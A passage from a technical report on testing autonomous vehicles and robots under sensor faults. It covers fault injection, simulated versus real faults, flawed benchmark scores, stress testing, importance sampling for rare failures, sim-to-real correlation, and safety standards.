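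On the test scenes, the basic rules account for much more of the improvement, about nine-tenths of the total gain in score. The two sets may differ in how many scenes begin with a stationary car. Distance per incident is also an unreliable measure on so few scenes, since the full system did worse on it than the previous version.

GuardLTF shows how a guard can fail when it relies on the same sensor as the driver. In most of LTF's failures, the planned path crossed the road edge by a few decimetres where LTF's own map still showed road. A rule that checks the plan against that map cannot detect this error, so the guard corrected only a minority of these exits. Road exits accounted for 38 of the 45 remaining incidents. The map also omits cyclists, so no rule based on it can make the vehicle stop for one.

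Shu and colleagues tested only with working cameras, and their rules have thresholds tuned to this one simulator, so the gain is weak evidence of what would happen with glare or a dirty lens.

### When the guard reads the same failed sensor

Sharing a sensor can make a planner and its guard much more likely to fail together. Suppose the planner misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the guard misses one in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss one obstacle in 100,000. But if half of the planner's misses occur because something blocks the camera, and the guard reads the same camera, both miss about one in 2,000. Improving the guard's software barely changes that rate, while giving the guard its own radar could bring it much closer to one in 100,000.

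Tesla faced this choice when it removed radar, and an internal paper entitled "Radar Saves Us" may show how the company weighed it. The paper's contents are not public, but NHTSA has asked for all related material as part of its inquiry. The agency considers the paper relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Adding a second sensor does not fully solve the problem, because heavy rain can weaken several kinds of sensor at once, and the software still has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

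A guard without a second view of the road can still use information that does not come from the camera. If the wheels are turning and successive images are identical, the camera has frozen. If a car tracked 20 metres ahead disappears between two frames, the guard can keep it in the plan for a few seconds, because a real car can't vanish that quickly. A limit on speed or steering angle doesn't need a camera, but it can't stop a car from driving steadily into an undetected obstacle.

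The guard can also treat any area it cannot see as possibly occupied. AutoVLA, the driving model discussed earlier, apparently did the opposite. A cautious rule would slow the car when dirt covers part of the view, provided the software recognizes that the dirt is blocking its view and does not mistake it for road.

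## What do fault-injection tests reveal, and where do they mislead?

Fault-injection tests can show which faults make a system fail and at which stage the failure starts. They predict how a system will perform in real use much less reliably, because simulated faults often differ from real ones and some scores barely depend on the sensors. When researchers tried the same camera faults on recorded data and on a physical car, none of the five worst fault settings on the recordings were among the five worst on the car.

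### Running a test

The tester first chooses a fault that could really happen. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can go wrong in each part of a car camera. A lens can crack, ice over or collect dirt, an image sensor can have dead pixels, and the processor can stop removing noise.

The tester then describes the fault precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses five fields: the type of fault, the condition that triggers it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it might cause. The faults in that paper are corrupted route commands, but the same fields suit sensor faults. For a delivery robot, a record might read "dirt on the left third of the lens, starting two metres before a doorway, lasting five seconds, at severity level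 2, possibly hiding a person".

In the sweep that follows, the robot runs each scenario once with clean sensing and once at every severity level, with the same start, goal, traffic and random seed, so that any difference comes from the fault. If the whole simulation shares one random-number generator, a fault that makes the planner draw extra numbers also changes the simulated pedestrians, so each part of the simulation needs its own generator.

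Possenti and colleagues' software offers four severity levels, from mild to extreme, and can gradually worsen faults such as an ageing lidar laser. Many of the settings for these levels are rules of thumb, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur are not equally severe.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs and what the car is doing. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated car tolerated a delayed pedal sensor during the first two minutes of a drive, but the same fault caused unacceptable engine speeds later. *FaultGene* (2026) found that sensor faults did little harm when a car was following another vehicle and the most harm when it was overtaking. A test that covers only quiet driving will miss these differences.

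Finally, the tester records the outcome of each closed-loop run and how close it came to failure. A robot that clears a doorpost by 2 centimetres and one that clears it by 30 both pass, but the first would probably fail with slightly more dirt on the lens.

### Why average accuracy can hide a failure

Many perception tests score each frame separately and average the results. The average ignores the order of the errors, which can determine whether a car stays on the road.

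Measurement errors with the same average size per frame can have very different effects on a car's path, depending on whether their direction varies. Suppose a car corrects its position in the lane ten times a second, each time removing 10% of the offset it measures, and every measurement is wrong by 30 centimetres. If the errors fall randomly to the left or right, the corrections mostly cancel, and the car typically strays about 7 centimetres from the centre. If the errors are always to the same side, the car settles 30 centimetres off centre. If it has only 25 centimetres to spare, it crosses the lane line in just under two seconds.

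An average can also leave out the worst runs. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, ran three camera-based position trackers on corrupted versions of one recorded drive. The hand-engineered ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in 62 of 101 attempts. Two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, returned a path every time, but their errors often exceeded 100 metres. Averaging only the completed runs would omit ORB-SLAM2's 39 failures and hide the difference between a missing position and a wrong one. A robot can switch to another sensor when its tracker stops, but a wrong position may reach the planner without warning.

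The corruption did not cause all of that drift. On eleven clean drives, the learned trackers already had median errors of 65 and 82 metres, against 8 metres for ORB-SLAM2.

### Finding where the failure starts

A final score does not show which part of the system failed. *Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) therefore measures the effect of degraded images at four successive stages of a system that plans with a world model. Lee and Zhang applied ten kinds of degradation to the same 50 simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to move a drawer, and compared each with a clean run.

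The first stage of the test measured how far the degradation moved the model's internal representation of the scene, as a multiple of the change during one normal step. The second stage gave the model the same planned actions with clean and degraded images, and measured how much of the difference remained in its predictions. The third used a fixed set of 300 candidate action sequences and checked where the best one under clean sensing ranked under degraded sensing. The last stage checked whether the arm completed the task.

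| Degradation | Change in representation | Share left in prediction | Median rank of the clean choice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 60% |
| Low light | 1.38 | 5% | 1 | 52% |
| Overexposure | 2.22 | 8% | 1 | 50% |
| An older image out of date | 0.79 | 4% | 1 | not given |
| Newest image out of date | 0.79 | 57% | 19 | not given |
| All images 5 steps late | not given | 33% | 32 | 66% |
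| All images 10 steps late | not given | 71% | 89.5 | 66% |

Overexposure changed the representation greatly, but the change had almost vanished by the time the model compared actions. When the newest image was out of date, the representation changed much less, but the planner's preferences changed much more. When Lee and Zhang restored only the newest image in a delayed sequence, the planner's decision moved closer to the one it made with clean input in seven of ten cases. For this planner, engineers should therefore prioritize delivering the newest image on time.

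Delay changed the planner's preferences most, yet the arm completed more tasks under delay. With only 50 tasks, all of the differences in completion rate could be chance. The arm can also open a drawer in several ways and correct errors when it replans, and the drawer does not move while the planner uses old images. The same delay would probably do more harm in traffic.

Lee and Zhang also checked whether each fault reached the planner. When they dropped 40% of new frames at random, the planner used at least one out-of-date image in 46 of the 50 tasks, but its newest image was out of date in only 21. A small drop in performance may therefore mean that the fault rarely affected the newest image. The results also depend on the model. In a second set of tasks, which involved moving a cube, DINO-WM, the study's main model, still solved 8 in low light of the 17 it had solved under clean sensing.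 Another world model, LeWM, still solved 2 of its 15.

A pipeline with explicit modules allows a more direct test. The engineer repeats a failed run but replaces one module's output with the exact answer from the simulator. If the robot now succeeds, that module's errors were necessary for the failure. Earlier experiments used this test to trace many navigation failures to the missing position. Look's driving study did not apply it to the crashes that both planners had.

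Engineers have to test modules together as well as separately. Suppose a robot fails 40 of 100 runs. It fails 36 when given exact positions, 34 when given exact obstacle data, and only 10 when given both. Each module alone seems to explain few failures, but in at least 20 of the 40 failed runs, either module's errors were enough to cause the failure. Replacing a module's output with exact data can also remove its delay, which makes its errors look more harmful than they are.

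An end-to-end policy has no position or object list to replace. The tester can still give it a clean image from one camera at a time, or measure its internal stages as Lee and Zhang did.

### Simulated faults and real ones

Most fault-injection software alters clean recordings, and the altered recordings may not affect a system the way real weather does. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded snow, fog and other difficult conditions on roads around Beijing, then simulated the same conditions on clean recordings. They trained object detectors on clean data and tested them on both sets. The table gives the average precision for cars (out of 100), with the range across simulators. It leaves out one simulator that seems not to have altered the camera images.

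| Condition | Sensor | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | Camera | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Moderate snow | Camera | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | Camera | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Light snow | Lidar | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Fog | Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned | Lidar | 40.2 | 3.7–6.8 |

Simulated fog was much too mild for the camera, and simulated misalignment was much too harsh for the lidar. The misalignment result probably arose because people marked the cars' true positions on the lidar data. A real misalignment between the two sensors leaves the lidar points at those positions, but the simulators moved the points away from them, so correct detections counted as errors.

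The real and simulated scenes also show different streets, so not all of the gap comes from the simulation. The lidar score is 33.2 under several simulated conditions, and this is probably the score on unaltered recordings. The detector scored far higher in real snow, presumably because the cars in those scenes were easier to detect.

Making artificial weather look real helps only partly. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in images, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real photographs. *CrowdCC* notes that this does not test whether models would rank the same way in real weather.

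Thomas and colleagues compared two position-tracking systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, under simulated and real conditions. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple image changes such as blur and brightness. DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons where the simulated effect took the depth of the scene into account. It was also more accurate with combined effects such as fog and low contrast, and in real rain and winter weather. But on a real evening drive DPVO was better by 11 metres, although DROID-SLAM had been better by 5.5 metres under the simulated lighting. Each real condition was tested on a single drive over a different route, so the results are weak evidence about any one condition. They do show that which system appears more robust can depend on the choice of simulated fault.

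### The same faults on a physical car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) injected faults into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 kilometres an hour along a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They tested an end-to-end network that steered from camera images and a modular stack that found obstacles with lidar. They first applied 72 faults to recorded data, then made 119 runs on the car with the faults that their software could produce fast enough.

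| Fault | Driver | Effect on recorded data | Result on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-like blur | Camera | Small steering error (0.23) | Failed at levels 3, 4 and 5 of 5 |
| Simulated raindrops | Camera | Larger steering error (0.80) | Finished at level 5 |
| Isolated false points | Lidar | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three levels |
| Randomly missing points | Lidar | Kept 74% of detections | Finished at level 3 of 3 |

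Across all faults, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. For lost lidar detections it was 0.40, and two of the five worst lidar settings on the recordings were also among the five worst on the road. The lidar results also show how averages can hide brief failures. In the runs that the car finished, the stack detected vehicles within 5 metres in at least 94% of cases. But parked cars briefly vanished from its output and reappeared, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

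These runs do not show which kind of driver is more robust, because the modular stack used lidar, a detailed map and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres, while the network had only a camera. The two sets of severity levels also have no common scale.

The researchers tried lower severity levels only after a failure at the highest. This saves time but assumes that harm grows with severity, which is not always true. In simulated rain, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 metres at the mildest level to 88 metres at the most severe. Speed also limited the tests. The modular stack needs a new lidar scan every 0.2 seconds, but two of the snow simulators took more than 20 seconds per scan. Software that slow would add a delay to the fault being tested.

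Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested driving with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun or wet ground. The original network finished one of twelve runs. It failed all three runs with real raindrops, although it had finished a slightly shorter route with simulated raindrops at the highest level. A second version, which had also been trained on artificially corrupted images, finished all twelve runs.

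Crude simulated faults can therefore be useful for training even when they are poor predictors. The size of the gain is uncertain because both networks had trained on the test street and the researchers made only three runs in each condition.

### Scores that reward standing still

Even a closed-loop test with a realistic fault is of little use if the score measures the wrong thing. *Comfortably Stuck* examines Bench2Drive, the driving benchmark whose robustness version appeared earlier in this report. The benchmark's comfort score is the share of a drive's one-second segments in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within set limits, so a stationary car passes every segment.

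A comfort score used on eight driving models had programming errors that made moving cars fail almost every time. The code assumed ten readings a second when there were twenty, which doubled the measured jerk, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates look 57 times too high. Across the eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. The two models with the highest comfort scores, VAD and UniAD, stood still for nearly half of the time and drove worst. In a fault-injection test, a camera failure that left the car stuck at a junction would therefore raise its comfort score. Correcting the errors and scoring each stretch of road instead of each second cut the correlation to 0.06.

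A second flaw affects the main driving score. The benchmark's standard controller often replaces the model's steering with steering towards the next route point, in some scenarios in more than half the frames. When the researchers switched off this override on ten routes, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 metres a second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6.

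That program would have 91% retention relative to UniAD's original score. With this controller, UniAD could look robust to camera faults in a test only because the camera had little influence on the steering. Testers can detect this problem if every comparison includes a program that uses no sensors.

The benchmark also introduced its own distribution shift. The route point was typically 5 metres ahead in training but 65 metres ahead in UniAD's test. Moving it closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

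### Plausible answers without an image

Vision-language models can give a sensible description of a road that isn't visible in the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues, introduces DriveBench, which tests twelve of these models on questions about driving scenes under 15 kinds of image corruption. The corruption hardly changed most of the models' scores but clearly reduced people's accuracy. The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. The table gives the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, such as whether another vehicle is turning or going ahead.

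| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People answered 93.3% of these questions correctly with clean images. Four of the seven models did about as well with no image as with a clean one, so their stable scores under fog or blur are no evidence of robust vision.

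Many of the questions contain a clue to the answer because they state where in the image the other vehicle appears, and a vehicle in the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time. In the dataset DriveBench takes its questions from, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going ahead", so Xie and colleagues rebalanced them.

Some models could recognize a bad image but did not mention it unless asked. When the question named the corruption, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, partly because it began to reply that it could not tell. A driving system that reports when it cannot tell is safer than one that guesses, but it gets a lower accuracy score. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were tested on answering questions rather than driving. The black-image test can be used on any system with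 a camera. If black images barely lower the system's score on a benchmark, that benchmark cannot measure robustness to camera faults.

### How to compare the two kinds fairly

A fair comparison of a hand-engineered pipeline and a learned policy starts by giving both the same sensors at the same rates, the same maps, positions and commands, and the same knowledge of the machine. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a classical controller followed an underwater pipeline with an error of 14.6 centimetres, close to the best learned policy's 14.2, without any training. But the controller had the simulator's exact equations of motion, which no engineer has for a real vehicle.

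A fair comparison also requires setting up both systems equally well. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) compares classical and learned controllers for a quadrotor and finds that unequal set-ups can lead to misleading conclusions. When both controllers were well designed, the classical one was more accurate in slow flight and the learned one in agile flight.

A comparison under sensor faults needs two rounds. In the first, neither the hand-engineered system's team nor the learned system's team knows the fault in advance, so the test measures how each system handles an unexpected fault. In the second, both teams receive the same recordings of the fault and the same time to respond. One team can adjust noise settings, filters and thresholds, and the other can retrain its policy on the recordings. The 2019 navigation experiments resemble only the first round. In the Passat experiment, the researchers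 retrained the network but did not retune the modular stack, so only the network got the preparation allowed in the second round.

The second round needs faults that neither team has seen, and these should differ from the earlier faults in kind as well as severity. For example, a team that prepared for blur and random noise could face glare and a frozen image. If the faults are familiar, a system may do well only because it has learned to recognize one simulator's version of dirt. A smaller set of runs with real dirt, rain and low sun can then show whether the ranking holds outside the simulator.

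The results should include each system's clean score, its score under each fault and its retention. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports all three for models that predict sensor readings, and uses the result for the worst fault instead of the average across faults. For robots, the results should also separate safe stops from crashes and include the program that uses no sensors.

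Equal preparation is the hardest condition to define because a week of an engineer's time and a week of computing have no common unit. One solution is to test both systems several times during the second round and plot their scores against the time and money spent. If the learned policy is ahead on the last day but the pipeline is still improving quickly, a later deadline might have reversed the ranking.

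## How can rare failures be found and counted before deployment?

Ordinary testing can show that failures are not common, but showing that they are very rare takes far too many runs. In simulation, stress testing searches for sensor errors that make a system fail, and importance sampling estimates how often failures would happen. Both methods need fewer runs than ordinary testing and work on hand-engineered and learned pipelines, but their results depend on the simulator and on the probabilities the tester assigns to the errors.

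### How many runs are enough?

A robot that completes 300 independent runs without a failure may still have a failure rate of 1%, since a robot with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general rule that after *n* cases without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's probability is about 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about three million runs without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in a million runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety.

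The rule only works if the runs are independent. Repeating each of ten routes thirty times does not give 300 independent tests of a robot that will later drive elsewhere. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly says that a claim about how robot hands handle unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not how many attempts they made.

Comparing two systems also takes many runs. Suppose a hand-engineered pipeline succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and a learned one in 84 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100), or 4.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the six-point lead runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the learned pipeline could be better. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

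The same scores can be more informative if both pipelines run the same 100 scenarios. Scenarios where both succeed or both fail don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only those where the results differ. Suppose the learned pipeline fails in all ten scenarios that defeat the hand-engineered one, and in six more. The test then uses only those six, which all favour the hand-engineered pipeline. If the two were equally good, six differing results would all favour the same pipeline only 3% of the time. Pairing helps much less if the pipelines fail in unrelated scenarios, which is quite possible when their designs are so different.

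Large paired tests are practical in simulation. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran fourteen robot arm policies on the same 8,000 pairs of tasks, each pair being a task with and without a change partway through. On physical robots, a sequential test can save some trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one that needs few trials when the difference between two policies is large. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% for a test of this kind.

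### Searching for the most likely failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Finding any failure is often easy but may not be useful. An optimizer that can add any error could erase a pedestrian from every reading, and almost any car would then crash.

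Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. In Koren, Alsaif and colleagues' *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing. At each step, a reinforcement learning program chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and what errors to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The program receives these rewards:

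- at each step, −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen disturbance and the average one
- for a collision, 0
- for a run that ends without a collision, −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian.

The large penalty drives the program above all to cause a collision, and the distance term steers it from near misses towards hits. The per-step penalty favours small, likely errors over large ones. The car used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, and the program found collisions by exploiting this.

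*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a much better system, a commercial rule-based planner for self-driving trucks. A car cuts in front of the truck, and the optimizer adds errors to the car's perceived position. In the noise model, a car 50 metres ahead has a typical position error of 2 metres along the road. The researchers also tried a diffusion model, repeatedly training it on the error sequences that brought the truck closest to a collision and then using it to generate new ones.

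| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Only the random runs measure how often crashes occur, because the optimizer chose the errors behind the 94.6%. The random runs show that the crash rate is probably below 0.15% under this noise model. Stress testing also found errors that were far less likely than those from the diffusion model and tended to resemble each other. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the diffusion model's nine collisions to the planner. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough.

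The noise model may also make some failures look less likely than they are. To cause a collision, the errors had to shift the car's perceived position to the left. The model scores each step's error separately, so it assigns an extremely low probability to a steady shift, but a miscalibrated sensor would produce the same shift in every frame.

A variant of the method could compare two pipelines directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search that runs two aircraft collision-avoidance programs side by side and rewards the optimizer when one fails and the other stays safe. The ordinary version found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters, although the sensors had no noise and only the pilots' movements varied.

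Adaptive stress testing needs no access to a system's internals, so it suits both kinds of pipeline. The tester does need control of the simulator and a place to insert the errors. Warner and colleagues changed the position of a tracked car, but a driving system that works directly from camera images has no such input. The optimizer would have to alter the images, which means choosing far more numbers.

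### Estimating how often a failure happens

Suppose a robot hits a doorpost if its camera drops all five frames during the approach, and the camera drops each frame independently with probability 0.05. The probability of a collision is 0.05⁵, so ordinary simulation would produce about one collision in 3.2 million runs.

Importance sampling makes errors more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for the higher error rate. If the simulated camera drops each frame with probability 0.5, all five frames disappear in 3.1% of runs. The tester weights each of these runs by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation, which is (0.05/0.5)⁵, or one in 100,000. A thousand runs produce about 31 collisions, so the estimate is 31 × 0.00001/1,000, or 3.1 in ten million, which matches the true probability. The typical error of this estimate is about 18%. Ordinary simulation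 would need roughly 100 million runs to be as accurate.

In this example the tester already knows which errors cause a collision. O'Kelly and colleagues had to search for the dangerous conditions, and used the cross-entropy method. It simulates a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling towards runs like these, and repeats. They tested two learned drivers on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. One driver relied mainly on lidar, and the other was an end-to-end network that also used camera images. They varied the positions, speeds and driving styles of the other vehicles, but not the sensor noise. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

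| Driver and threshold | Sampling | Runs | Dangerous runs per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Random | 1,300,000 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Random | 100,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Lidar, 0.14 s | Importance | 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | Random | 50,000 | 43 | 9 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | Importance | 50,000 | 19 | 3 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. For the lidar driver, however, learning where to sample took another 500,000 runs. With the same total of 600,000 runs, random sampling would have had a standard error of about 0.5, lower than the 0.9 from importance sampling. Importance sampling saves more runs when failures are rarer or when learning where to sample takes fewer runs, as it did for the camera driver (20,000).

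The two estimates for the camera driver differ by about two and a half standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that the learned sampling rarely produced some kinds of dangerous runs. This would make the learned-sampling estimate too low and its standard error too small.

Corso and colleagues also describe multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one run in ten comes within 5 metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of those hits it, the probability of a collision is one in 1,000. At each stage, the software makes new variations of the runs that got closest, so no stage relies on a rare event happening by chance. Like importance sampling, this method treats the system as a black box and works for both hand-engineered and learned pipelines.

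### When errors come in bursts

Real cameras often lose several frames in a row, for example because of a loose connector. Suppose the camera in the doorpost example still drops 5% of its frames overall, but after dropping one it drops the next with probability 0.8. The probability of losing all five is then 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or 2.0%, about 65,000 times higher than if the drops were independent.

The simulated runs are still usable, but each collision should have a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.00001. A tester who kept the old weights would still get 3.1 in ten million, and running more simulations would only make that wrong answer look more precise. Testers therefore need recordings that show both the overall share of lost frames and how long the bursts last.

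Correlated errors can also invalidate a safety guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot that keeps scanning until it has enough evidence that its path is clear. Its guaranteed limit on collision risk assumes that sensor errors are independent. In 54 simulated scenarios with strong independent noise, the robot had no collisions but failed to finish 14. With a persistent bias, the guarantee no longer applied and the robot finished none of the scenarios, because it stopped safely to verify its path in 52 and found no plan in the other two. A robot that always took a fixed number of scans finished 30 of the biased scenarios and collided in seven.

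### Predicting failures from edited images

For robot arms that work from camera images, building an accurate simulator can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits real photographs instead. An image generator changes the first image of each task, for example by turning the light blue or adding a person beside the table. The software then compares the policy's internal features for the edited image with those for ordinary training images, and flags the edited image if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

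The software sets the threshold based on the policy's normal success rate. If the policy usually succeeds 65% of the time, the software flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 80% of images with blue light, it predicts a 20% success rate under that light.

More than 500 trials on a physical robot tested the predictions for two diffusion policies under twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points, so it could account for the first policy's error but not all of the second's. The method correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce the first policy's success rate much more than a person standing nearby would. The actual rate fell from about 65% to 10% with the new height and hardly changed with the person nearby.

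The predictions also helped in choosing new training data. About 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions raised success there two- to sevenfold.

This method needs access to the policy's internal features, so it doesn't apply directly to a hand-engineered pipeline. It also can't predict the effect of anything the first image doesn't show, such as a heavier object or a delay that starts later. The twelve changes were all to the scene rather than the sensor. The same procedure could use blurred or dirty images, but Majumdar and colleagues did not test this.

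### Do simulated rankings hold in reality?

A simulator can rank systems correctly even when its success rates are inaccurate, but it does not always. In the home-robot trials described earlier, the end-to-end policy that did best in simulation never succeeded in a real home.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how well simulated scores predict real ones. They scanned a laboratory room, rebuilt it in the Habitat simulator, and tested nine learned navigation models with the same obstacles and goals, making 405 runs in each version. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Almost all the models reached nearly every goal in simulation, partly because they had learned to slide along walls, whereas the real robot stops when it touches one.

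When Kadian and colleagues switched off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.84. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number whose order by path-weighted score differed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five. They chose this setting because it gave the best match for these nine models, so the match might be worse for others. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

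Recent simulators for robot arms often match reality better:

- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real attempts to pick up objects. It has fewer real trials for opening and closing things, so those results are less certain.
- *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned world model as the simulator and reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies.
- *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general manipulation and 0.74 for all tasks. These figures compare one policy's results on different tasks, so they indicate which tasks are hard, not which policy is better.
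- Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, compared two policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task. The simulator picked the same winner as the physical robot in eight. But each policy had only 20 real trials per combination, so some of the real rankings could be wrong too.

Simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly even when simulation ranks the wrong policy first. Suppose four policies succeed 10%, 40%, 80% and 84% of the time in reality, and 12%, 42%, 85% and 79% in simulation. The correlation is 0.99, but the third policy does best in simulation while the fourth does best in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends rank-based measures, including one that penalizes a wrong order more when the difference in real success rates is large.

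These studies mostly tested learned policies with sensors that were working normally. They do not show whether a simulator would correctly rank a hand-engineered pipeline against a learned one in fog, where the simulated fault may be unrealistic.

Testers can use real trials to correct some of a simulator's errors. They run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, measure the average difference between the results, and use it to adjust the results of a larger set of simulated runs. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this reduces the number of physical trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results are closely correlated, but not at all when they are unrelated.

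### What standards and rules require

Standards for automated vehicles require manufacturers to deal with sensor limitations, but largely let them choose how. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a working camera. Manufacturers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known ones, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers cameras that break.

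UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard does not set a maximum collision rate or require a particular kind of software.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It uses a safety case and requires manufacturers to have a safety management system. The proposal for a companion Global Technical Regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The safety case has to cover the entire driving task, including perceiving the surroundings, so sensor limitations fall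 within it. Each country implements the technical regulation through its own domestic process (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Monitoring after deployment can show that a noise model is wrong. If a manufacturer's simulations predict one dangerous loss of camera view per million kilometres and its vehicles record ten in the first million, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The manufacturer may have treated bursts of lost frames as independent errors, or the simulator may have left out a fault that occurs on real roads.
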